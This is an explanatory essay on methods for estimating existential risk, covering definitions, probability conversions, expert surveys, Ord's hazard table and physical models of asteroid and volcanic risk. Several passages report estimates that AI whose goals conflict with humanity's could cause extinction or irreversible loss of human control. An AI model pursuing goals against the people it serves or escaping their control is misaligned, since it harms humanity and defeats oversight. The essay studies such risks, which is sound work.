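# Estimating existential risk: how far the numbers rest on judgement, and whether more rigorous methods are possible

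## What is being estimated when someone gives a probability of catastrophe?

Existential risk is the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of what its future could have held. In recent decades, a growing number of researchers have tried to estimate its probability, both overall and for single hazards such as asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. People use such figures to argue about which dangers deserve attention and money first. Some of the figures come from physical data, but many others come from the opinion of one person or a small group, as Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) found in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood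 of Existential Hazards*.

Two people who both give a 5% probability of catastrophe may have different events or time periods in mind, and they may make different assumptions about whether governments will act on the danger.

### Extinction, collapse and global catastrophe

Even extinction, which seems the easiest of these events to define, needs a careful definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the worry must be about *premature* extinction. It also need not be a catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species, or gave way to successors with comparable intelligence and capacity for well-being. She therefore defines the event as the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

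Most people who study the subject find that still too narrow. A nuclear war or a pandemic could leave survivors at subsistence level who never rebuild an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime could use new technology to take permanent control of the world, or extreme climate change could permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support. People would go on living in all these cases, but Greaves treats them as candidates for the same category as extinction because the loss could be almost as great. "Existential catastrophe" is the wider term that covers them. Using it requires someone to judge which futures would be about as bad as extinction, which is partly a question of values. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) raise this concern in *Existential Risk Assessment*, noting that such terms can be either normative or purely descriptive.

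*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* defines societal collapse as a steep decline in a society's capacity to perform essential functions such as providing food, housing and security. Societies can recover from collapse, and only a collapse without recovery counts as an existential catastrophe.

"Global catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. According to *No Place to Hide*, a 2026 paper on regional resilience, the term most commonly means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within months to years. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) reserve "global catastrophic risk" for a loss of 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply, and call a 10% loss "decimation". They concede that the cut-offs are partly arbitrary, but say that a 10% loss has a precedent and a 25% loss does not. Other writers use the terms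 more loosely. Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), told its readers in a letter that existential catastrophe is "roughly synonymous" with global catastrophe, and Beard and colleagues use "existential risk" to cover extinction, the collapse of civilisation and any major catastrophe commonly associated with either.

### Why probability and severity go together

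Baum turned the question of thresholds into an argument about method in a 2020 reply to Beard and colleagues, which GCRI has summarised. An existential catastrophe is by definition an event whose harm passes some minimum, wherever one sets the minimum. Its probability is therefore the probability that something passes that minimum, and nobody can work this out without studying how bad the event could get. For a single hazard Baum splits the probability in two:

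*P*(existential catastrophe) = *P*₁ × *P*₂

Here *P*₁ is the probability that the initial event happens, say a nuclear war. *P*₂ is the probability that the event, once it has happened, has a severity *S* at or above the threshold *S*ₜ. To find *P*₂, an analyst needs a probability distribution for *S* and must add up the part at or above *S*ₜ. An analyst can estimate *P*₁ using the usual conventions of risk analysis, but *P*₂ depends on how well the survivors cope, which is a very different subject.

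The probability someone gives for a nuclear catastrophe depends heavily on how severe an outcome they are estimating. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) cite modelling in which a war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion people and one between Russia and the United States over 5 billion, mostly through crop failure, but they think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Another modelling team expects less soot and milder effects. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a large nuclear war this century is 10%, the chance that such a war kills at least a tenth of humanity is 50%, and the chance that it leads to extinction is 0.5%. The risk of global catastrophe from nuclear war is then 5% and the risk of extinction is 0.05%, so the same beliefs give two estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

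The threshold may itself be uncertain. Nobody knows how many deaths or failed states would make recovery impossible, so a careful analyst needs a second probability distribution for where the threshold lies. For asteroids, the threshold is a diameter. Ord explained to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that astronomers treat objects more than 10 kilometres across as extinction threats and those between 1 and 10 kilometres as possible causes of a severe global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that Baum would set the threshold for potential global catastrophe at 100 metres. Small asteroids hit the Earth far more often than large ones, so a lower threshold gives a higher probability of catastrophe, even if astronomers agree on how often asteroids of each size hit.

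### Per century and per year

Published estimates cover a year, a century, or the time left until 2100, and converting between them takes a little algebra. If the annual risk *r* stays constant, the chance of getting through 100 years is (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰. The risk for the century is then *R* = 1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰, and running the formula backwards gives *r* = 1 − (1 − *R*)^(1/100). Ord's 1 in 6 works out at about 0.18% a year, or 1 in 550. The same constant rate over other periods gives the following:

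| Period | Risk at a constant 0.18% a year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.18% |
| 10 years | 1.8% |
| 74 years (end of 2026 to end of 2100) | 13% |
| 100 years | 17% |
| 1,000 years | 84% |

Dividing a risk per century by 100 to get a yearly figure works tolerably for small risks, and turns 1 in 6 into 0.17% a year. Multiplying to cover longer periods can give impossible results, since ten centuries at 1 in 6 would come to 167%.

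The constant rate is assumed for convenience, and Ord does not think the risk is the same every year. His two largest risks are artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics, and he told Wiblin and colleagues in 2020 that he did not really think either could cause a catastrophe in the next year, though both could well do so within a hundred. On that view, the risk in 2021 was far below 0.18%, and the risk in some later years must be well above it. The annual figure is useful for comparing estimates but is a poor guide to the risk in any particular year.

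Ord also dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come long before the deaths. For an asteroid, that could be the last day on which a deflection mission or a programme of food stockpiling would still have worked. For climate change, it could be a point of no return in this century, followed by a collapse in a later one. Ord's estimate for the next hundred years includes the climate case, but a forecaster who dates catastrophes by their deaths would leave it out.

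### Frequencies and degrees of belief

In this literature, a "probability" can be either a frequency estimate or a subjective probability. A frequency estimate comes from counting how often similar events have happened. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that a person uses to express how strongly they believe something will happen. Beard and colleagues observe that subjective probabilities dominate research on existential risk, though frequency estimates are more common in some areas, such as public health.

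Any frequency estimate needs a reference class, the set of past cases that the analyst treats as similar enough to count. Ord puts the chance of a strike by an asteroid 10 kilometres across at about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. But astronomers believe they have found all four asteroids of that size in near-Earth orbits, and have plotted their paths, and none will hit in the next hundred years. That lowers the chance for the coming century to at most a hundredth of the average, or about 1 in 150 million. The first figure is correct for centuries in general, but applying it to this century would ignore what astronomers have found.

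Even if an event has never happened, past data can put an upper limit on its probability. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural hazards had carried an annual extinction risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million; at 1 in 87,000, it would have been about 10%. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) therefore concludes that the annual risk from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting the survival of the whole genus *Homo* instead lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000, so the choice of reference class alone changes the answer tenfold. Even so, natural risk is a favourable case. The same record is much less useful for estimating the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered pandemics, because nuclear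 weapons existed for hardly any of those years and no engineered pandemic occurred in them.

When there are too few past cases to count, people rely on degrees of belief. A person starts with a prior, the probability they assign before considering new evidence, and updates it using Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest with odds, where the new odds are the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not. These probabilities are subjective but not arbitrary, since the person should give reasons that others can challenge.

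In most of science the choice of prior hardly matters, because evidence accumulates and eventually outweighs it. If two people have priors of 1% and 10%, evidence that favours the event by 10,000 to 1 brings them to 99.0% and 99.9%, so they practically agree. Evidence that favours it by only 2 to 1 brings them to 2% and 18%, almost as far apart in proportion as before. Evidence about existential risk is sparse, and Beard and colleagues conclude that priors carry disproportionate weight in this field.

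A probability is also different from its author's confidence in it. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and someone who has never seen it may both give heads 50%, but a run of ten heads should barely change the first person's estimate and may well change the second's. An annual risk of 1 in 2,000 could summarise a long and solid record, or it could be the average of the estimates from two theories that someone finds equally plausible, one implying 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 100,000. In the second case, a single good study might double the figure or divide it by about fifty.

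Authors can convey this by giving a range, but few do so for subjective estimates. Beard and colleagues found that experts tended instead to give a precise number and qualify it with vague language. Ord was more open than most. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the figures in his summary table were his own estimates, good to about a factor of ten, and that he had tried to keep them separate from the scientific numbers in the rest of the book.

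### What the estimate assumes about people

Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 depends partly on a forecast of human behaviour. He expects people to take the dangers more seriously as the technologies mature and near misses accumulate. He said in the same interview that if the world mostly went on ignoring the dangers, his figure for the century would be about 1 in 3, twice as high for the same hazards.

He chose the lower figure partly because "business as usual" is ambiguous: it could mean that precautions stay at their present level or that they keep growing on their present trend. Beard and colleagues, by contrast, generally take risk assessments to assume that people will continue mitigating risks about as much as they did at the time. They suspect that this assumption overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better governance, though they acknowledge that economic development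 could also make global systems more fragile. Either convention is workable if the author states it, but otherwise a reader assessing a new safety measure cannot tell whether the estimate already includes its effect.

Publishing an estimate can also change the risk, because people may respond to it. Kemp and colleagues point out that "nuclear winter", the idea that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests, raised public concern and spurred efforts at disarmament in 1983. A warning that succeeds like this lowers the risk it describes, and may later look exaggerated as a result. A reassuring estimate could raise the risk if it led governments to take fewer precautions.

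Estimates of risk can also change when the danger has not. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, illustrates the difference with two changes in the outlook for the climate. The first is that greenhouse gas emissions are now heading well below the worst of the standard scenarios, partly because people acted, and this reduced the risk itself. The second concerns climate sensitivity, roughly the warming that follows if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used to give a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C and has narrowed it to between 2.5 and 4°C. Scientists learned that the extreme values were less probable than they had feared, but the climate's actual sensitivity had not fallen. Both changes are reasons to lower an estimate of existential risk, but only the first is evidence that policy has worked.

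### Nobody to mark the answer

The usual way to check probabilities is to collect many of them and see whether events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. This can't be done for human extinction, which has never happened and could happen only once. Beard and colleagues quote Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic claims "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) tried three approaches to estimating the risk of extinction from bioweapons because they had no historical record to use, and they asked readers to treat the results as initial guesses.

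Waiting for the outcome does not help much either. If humanity goes extinct by 2100, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. If it does not, that outcome is consistent with forecasts of 10%, 1% and 0.001%. A scoring rule, the formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is known, would give the last two almost the same score on a single question. Catastrophes that leave survivors are hard to check for a different reason, which is that the loss must be permanent to count as existential. Greaves points out that people living just after a totalitarian takeover of the world could not be certain that it would last, so they would not know whether an existential catastrophe had happened.

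## Where do the published estimates come from?

Nobody can check these probabilities against outcomes, so readers have to judge them by how their authors arrived at them. To do this systematically, Beard and colleagues spent several years gathering published figures, and their 2020 review covers 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Of the 66 sources they counted, 45%, or about 30, relied at least partly on the opinion of the author or other people, with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. This group included every source that discussed AI.

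The reviewers did not find this surprising. Many sciences use expert opinion successfully to handle uncertainty, and other methods have little evidence to draw on when an event has never happened. The reviewers were more concerned about how people had formed and reported their opinions. The remaining sources also involve judgement. An analyst who works from the geological record, for example, still has to interpret it.

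### Ten ways to arrive at a number

Beard and colleagues sorted the methods into ten families and rated each from Very Low to High on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence. The uncertainty criterion is how well it lets people express their doubts and correct their biases. Accessibility is whether a small research group has the time and expertise to use it, and utility is whether its results are credible and helpful to people choosing policies. The ratings are the authors' informal judgements, and asterisks mark those they were less sure of.

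| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments, which reason from general premises such as humanity's place in its own history | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Extrapolation and toy models, which are simple calculations from past events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees, which break a failure into the events that would cause it | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
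| Bayesian networks, which link many variables by conditional probabilities | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Large scientific models adapted to extreme cases | High | High | Very Low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Surveys that give some respondents more weight | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, in which experts may train, discuss and revise | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
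| Prediction markets, in which people trade on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

Some of the ratings describe a method's potential rather than its record. Bayesian networks score well, but when the review appeared nobody had applied them directly to existential risk, and the evidence in their favour came from fields such as industrial safety and flood modelling. Nobody had used weighted surveys for this purpose either, and no superforecasters had estimated the chance of human extinction, though some have since done so in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

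The lowest-rated family contains the "doomsday argument". In one version, we are unlikely to be living in the first 5% of human history, so that history is unlikely to last more than 20 times as long as it already has. Writers have reached very different conclusions from versions of this argument. One gave humanity a less than 2.5% chance of ending within the next 5,100 years, and another gave it a 20% chance of ending within the next century. The results depend on whether the writer counts years or people and how they spread the risk over time. Beard and colleagues still see some use for such arguments in choosing a prior.

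Tonn and Stiefel (2013) had reached a harsher verdict earlier, in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*. They said that no existing estimate of the risk of human extinction rested on a rigorous method suited to the task. They compared seven methods, several of which a single person could use. In the simplest, the person thinks over everything they know and gives a number. In the "whole evidence Bayesian" approach, the person divides the danger into mutually exclusive threats, then estimates how likely each one is to occur and to cause extinction. A reader who disagrees about one threat can change the estimate for it and recalculate the total.

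In "evidential reasoning", the person making the estimate states how far each piece of evidence supports survival and how far it supports extinction. The two numbers need not add up to 100%. In an example from Beard and colleagues, the person might consider evidence of how well people adapt to environmental change and assign 30% to surviving the next 1,000 years and 10% to not surviving, leaving 60% uncommitted. A formula then combines the numbers from all the evidence. In another method, the person imagines extinction scenarios until they have covered most of the possibilities, and only then estimates what share of all futures end in extinction. These techniques require little more than writing down one's assumptions and reasoning, but Beard and colleagues found no case in which anyone had applied them well to existential risk.

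Tonn and Stiefel recommended combining methods. In their full proposal, a panel of experts would see the results of every method before making a final judgement. Beard and colleagues objected that this would blend perspectives that are more useful when kept separate, and that the extra work might discourage researchers from starting.

Replying to the 2020 review, Baum points out in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that the methods rated well on rigour, uncertainty and utility were rated badly on accessibility, so the easier methods give poorer results. The one clear exception in the table is weighted surveys, which are hard to run and also score poorly on everything else. If better methods need more resources, the large number of one-person estimates partly reflects how small the research groups are.

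Beard and colleagues answered in *Existential Risk Assessment* that they broadly agreed with him but also saw easy gains in how researchers choose and apply their methods. Their own review supports this, citing evidence that a few hours of training can teach most people to state the uncertainty of their opinions reliably. Yet few of those who had published subjective estimates reported any such training. Beard and colleagues blame concern for reputation, because an author who admits to uncertainty may look less credible, and one who sets out the reasoning gives critics something to attack.

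### The origins of some well-known figures

The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that the odds of our present civilisation surviving to 2100 were no better than fifty-fifty. Beard and colleagues class this as an individual opinion given without clear reasoning. They also describe it as an estimate of human extinction, although Rees was writing about civilisation, and the two probabilities could be very different.

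The *Stern Review*, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or 9.5% a century. Its lead author, the economist Nicholas Stern, needed a discount rate, the rate at which an economic analysis gives less weight to benefits further in the future. He thought the main ethical reason for giving less weight to future people was that they might never exist, so he needed a number for that possibility. Stern assumed the 0.1% for this calculation and did not derive it from a study of hazards, but it is now included among published extinction estimates.

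The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential catastrophe below 25%. According to Beard and colleagues, he seems to have started with a prior based on analytical arguments and adjusted it for what he called "the balance of evidence". His estimate therefore has more reasoning behind it than Rees's, but nobody else could repeat the adjustment.

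In 2008 Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimates were 19% for human extinction before 2100 and 5% for extinction caused by superintelligent AI. Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" and named several biases that had probably affected them. Beard and colleagues add that people who fill in a survey at a conference can easily influence one another. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a report on a later survey, points out that the AI question left out catastrophes after 2100 and those that humanity would survive, both of which many later surveys include.

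Ord's total of 1 in 6 is better documented, since *The Precipice* breaks it down by hazard. These are his figures for the next hundred years:

| Hazard | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
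| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

If the hazards are independent, they combine to about 18%, close to Ord's total of 1 in 6. The top four rows alone come to 17.6%. The hazards with the best physical data, those from space and volcanoes, add about a hundredth of a percentage point, so setting them to zero would not noticeably change the total. The total depends almost entirely on his judgement about AI, engineered diseases and two open-ended categories, one of them for dangers nobody has thought of yet. In the book he says that the figures show the right order of magnitude, but that each could easily be three times higher or lower. If the risk from AI were 1 in 30, at the lower end of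 that range, the total would fall to about 12%. His later *The Precipice Revisited* gave reasons for lowering the climate figure, but even removing that row would leave the total at about 1 in 6.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The most prominent surveys of opinion about AI come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has polled people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the most recent round, which ran in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. (AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.)

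The first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents. They judged the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by dividing their probability among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Human extinction was given as an example of the worst outcome, and the median probability for that outcome was 5%.

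The five medians were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, which add up to only 80%. Each respondent's answers should add up to 100%, because the five outcomes cover every possibility, but the medians don't have to. Similarly, Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying the median probability of superintelligence by the median probability that it would then kill everyone may give a very different number from the median answer to the direct question.

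Later rounds asked more directly about the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on the 2023 round, in which 1,321 people answered this version. Their median answer was 5%, and the mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very large numbers. With the lowest and highest 5% of answers excluded, the rest still ranged from 0% to 70%.

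For the December 2024 round, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the extinction or disempowerment question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The commentator Richard Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more.

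The median doubled in about a year, but opinion probably changed less than this suggests. Portfolio also reports that, across three versions of the question combined, 51% of 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10% or higher. If a few more had chosen a lower figure, the median would have dropped below 10%, and it might well have been 5% again because people tend to answer in round numbers. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they cannot reflect anything researchers learned in 2025 or 2026.

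AI Impacts defends the consistency of its results. Every respondent who completed the survey answered two different questions about outcomes similar to extinction, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023 three of the four question versions in use had a median answer of 5% and the other 10%, so the result is unlikely to come from one odd phrasing. This consistency doesn't show that the respondents are right, and *Portfolio* notes that the researchers who ran the survey question how accurate even experts can be about an unprecedented risk.

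Beard and colleagues urged researchers to replace unstructured surveys on AI with more deliberate methods, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts see an anonymous summary of one another's answers and reasons, then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of 24 AI risks each a more than 10% probability of "catastrophic outcomes" between 2025 and 2030. The examples of such an outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Forecasting studies often define a global catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity, a threshold more than a hundred times higher than a million deaths, so these probabilities cannot be used as estimates of existential risk.

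### The statements of September 2026

Other AI estimates became public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of racing to build systems they could not fully control. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. Each such estimate, known in the field as a p(doom), is one person's subjective probability.

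The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate correctly, but the summary above the article attributes the figure to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and dates the catastrophe to "this decade". The estimate was Hubinger's alone and covered about ten years, while "this decade" leaves only about four. At a constant rate, a 10% risk is 1.0% a year if spread over ten years and 2.6% a year if spread over four.

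Other people in the industry gave higher estimates. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, says that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a number he called absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss. Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees are not a representative sample.

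*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds that Irving's 50% came without a time horizon, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Under that condition, Williams's figure implies a risk of about 33% a year, more than 30 times the lower end of Hubinger's. Irving's figure cannot be converted into an annual rate. Some warnings had no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which readers could take to mean 1% or 30%.

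Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to such claims on principle. She told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Her objection applies more strongly to some of these figures than to others. If humanity survives to 2036, that will be only slight evidence against Hubinger's 10%, because he thought survival likely. If it survives to 2029 with no regulation or slowdown, that will be much stronger evidence against Williams's 70%. Irving's 50% has no date attached, so there is no point at which survival would show it to be wrong.

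### How old numbers stay in use

Beard and colleagues found that researchers on existential risk often go on citing poorly made estimates when better ones exist. One of their examples is the volcanologist Robert Decker's 1990 estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt. Existential risk researchers cite it widely, although it is higher than most other estimates and many volcanologists regard it as pessimistic. Decker used geological data, so basing an estimate on data does not by itself prevent the problem.

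Another example is a 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani on why we see no sign of life elsewhere in the universe. Several authors cite it as a source for the probability of human extinction. Pisani never published it, and Beard and colleagues could find no copy online, so readers cannot check the calculation.

An estimate is also more likely to keep being cited if a famous person made it. Beard and colleagues observe that the media and policymakers often welcome individual estimates, especially from a high-profile academic or a celebrity, and that people seem to accept a known individual's judgement more readily than a group judgement that includes it. The most convenient number to quote may therefore come from one of the methods they rated lowest.

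AI systems can also pass on older estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, word for word. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the researchers. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo the training data, including published polls, and may suggest a consensus that does not exist among people. A chatbot's estimate may therefore not be an independent check on a survey.

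## How far can past events and physical models go?

The estimated probability of an asteroid impact depends less on opinion than that of any other hazard. Astronomers can count the asteroids near the Earth, watch small ones hit it, and calculate where the large ones will be decades from now. Researchers have applied parts of the same approach to volcanoes, solar storms, pandemics and wars, but these hazards have shorter or patchier records and no orbits to track.

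### Counting asteroids

Astronomers estimate an impact rate by multiplying the number of asteroids of a given size by the chance that each one hits the Earth. *NEOMOD 3* (2024) estimates that about 830 near-Earth objects are more than a kilometre across, give or take 60. Each has roughly a 0.2% chance of hitting the Earth in a million years, so on average one hits about every 640,000 years. About 20,000 objects are larger than 140 metres, and one of those hits about every 20,000 years. Objects over 5 kilometres hit about once every 33 million years.

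The count needs correcting because telescopes find some asteroids more easily than others. In a worked example in the same paper, dark asteroids make up a quarter of all those of a given size but only 2.5% of those above a given brightness. Infrared telescopes detect dark objects more easily, so astronomers combine infrared and visible-light surveys. Converting brightness into size is still the largest source of error they can identify, and may partly explain why groups get different totals. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known asteroids over a kilometre and estimates that 50 more remain to be found, for a total of 924.

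Published estimates of the yearly chance that an object over 140 metres will hit the Earth differ about fiftyfold. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) lists estimates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000. Its own figure of 1 in 11,000 comes from a simulation of 5 million asteroids in which three hit the Earth. The figure would have been 1 in 17,000 with two hits and 1 in 8,300 with four.

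Small asteroids hit Earth often enough that researchers can check modelled impact rates against observations. *NEOMOD 3* implies that an asteroid larger than 10 metres should hit about every 40 years, whereas observations of fireballs suggest about one every 10 years. The paper calls this "a problem" and suggests that small asteroids may be darker, and therefore larger, than the model assumes. Kilometre-size impacts are too rare to check in this way.

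For large asteroids, however, astronomers can improve on an average rate. One impact every 640,000 years is a risk of 1 in 6,400 per century. If none of the 874 known objects will hit in the next hundred years, the risk comes only from the 50 undiscovered ones and falls to about 1 in 120,000, excluding comets. According to *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (2023), asteroids over a kilometre accounted for an estimated 90% of the risk from asteroid impacts, so astronomers aimed to find 90% of them.

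Physics can also help estimate how severe an impact would be. Dai and Timmermann (2024), in *Climatic and ecological responses to medium-sized asteroid collision*, used a climate model to simulate impacts by asteroids between 0.3 and 1 kilometre across. One asteroid in this class, Bennu, has a 1 in 2,700 chance of hitting the Earth in 2182. In one simulation, described in IBS Center for Climate Physics' *Scientists simulate asteroid collision effects on climate and plants*, the impact put 400 million tons of dust into the atmosphere, and the researchers calculated the changes in temperature, rainfall and plant growth. Such a model can estimate how far plant growth would fall, but the number of people who would then starve also depends on food stocks, trade and government, which impact physics doesn't cover.

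### How the odds for 2024 YR4 changed

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It is about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a region but no threat to humanity as a whole. Monitoring centres soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The probability passed 1% in late January 2025, as observations came in almost daily (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). It peaked at 3.1% and had fallen to 0.004% by 24 February, according to the final notice from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025).

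ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) calls the rise and fall in the estimated chance of impact "an expected and understood pattern". Suppose, in a simplified case, that early observations show only that the asteroid will pass somewhere along a line 1.27 million kilometres long that includes the Earth. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if every point on the line is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations might shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres with the Earth still on it, which raises the chance to 3%. A little more data then rules out the part of the line that contains the Earth, and the chance drops to almost zero.

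Astronomers had ruled out a collision with the Earth, but the asteroid still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the data needed to reproduce this number. The asteroid's predicted position in 2032, measured from the Earth along one axis, was 269,000 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 23,000. It would hit the Moon if the true figure lay between 257,870 and 260,500. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation has about 4% of its area in that range.

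In February 2026 the team observed the asteroid with the James Webb Space Telescope, two years before any ground-based telescope could have found it again. The new estimate of its position was 280,610 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 720 kilometres. The strip was now about 28 standard deviations away, so de Wit and colleagues ruled out a lunar impact. They also ruled out any collision with the Earth in the next 100 years.

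The earlier figures of 3% and 4% were not mistakes, since about 97 in 100 asteroids given a 3% chance of hitting should miss. Astronomers also gave Apophis, an asteroid roughly 375 metres across, an almost 3% chance of impact in 2004, but excluded the impact after finding the asteroid in images taken three months before its discovery. In May 2026 the European Space Agency listed 1,969 possible impactors, according to ESA's NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter May 2026* (2026). Astronomers can revise the probability for each of them with further observations and will eventually see whether it hits, but no similar check is available for the other hazards.

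### Volcanoes and solar storms

A super-eruption throws out more than 1,000 billion tonnes of material. Volcanologists estimate how often this happens by dating old deposits, and have to allow for eruptions whose traces have eroded or lie buried. A 2004 study put the average interval between 45,000 and 714,000 years. A University of Bristol group's later best guess was 17,000 years, ZME Science (2017) reports. The new rate is about 3 to 42 times the old one, although no super-eruption had happened in the meantime. Decker's pessimistic 1990 estimate is part of the same dispute over how often super-eruptions happen.

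Even a reliable eruption rate would not show how often a super-eruption causes an existential catastrophe. At the Bristol rate, Ord's 1 in 10,000 for the next hundred years implies that about one super-eruption in 60 would be an existential catastrophe. At the slow end of the 2004 range, it implies about five in seven. At the Bristol rate, *Homo sapiens* would have lived through about a dozen super-eruptions in 200,000 years, which makes the one-in-60 figure easier to believe. The best-known super-eruption, at Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people, but *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) calls this a speculative hypothesis.

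The rate of extreme solar storms is hard to estimate because so few have been recorded. The Carrington event, a geomagnetic storm in 1859, would do great damage to power grids if it happened today. If one storm of that size has occurred in 170 years of observation, the standard 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from one in 6,700 years to one in 31 years. Over the next ten years, that range corresponds to a chance of between 0.15% and 28% of another such storm.

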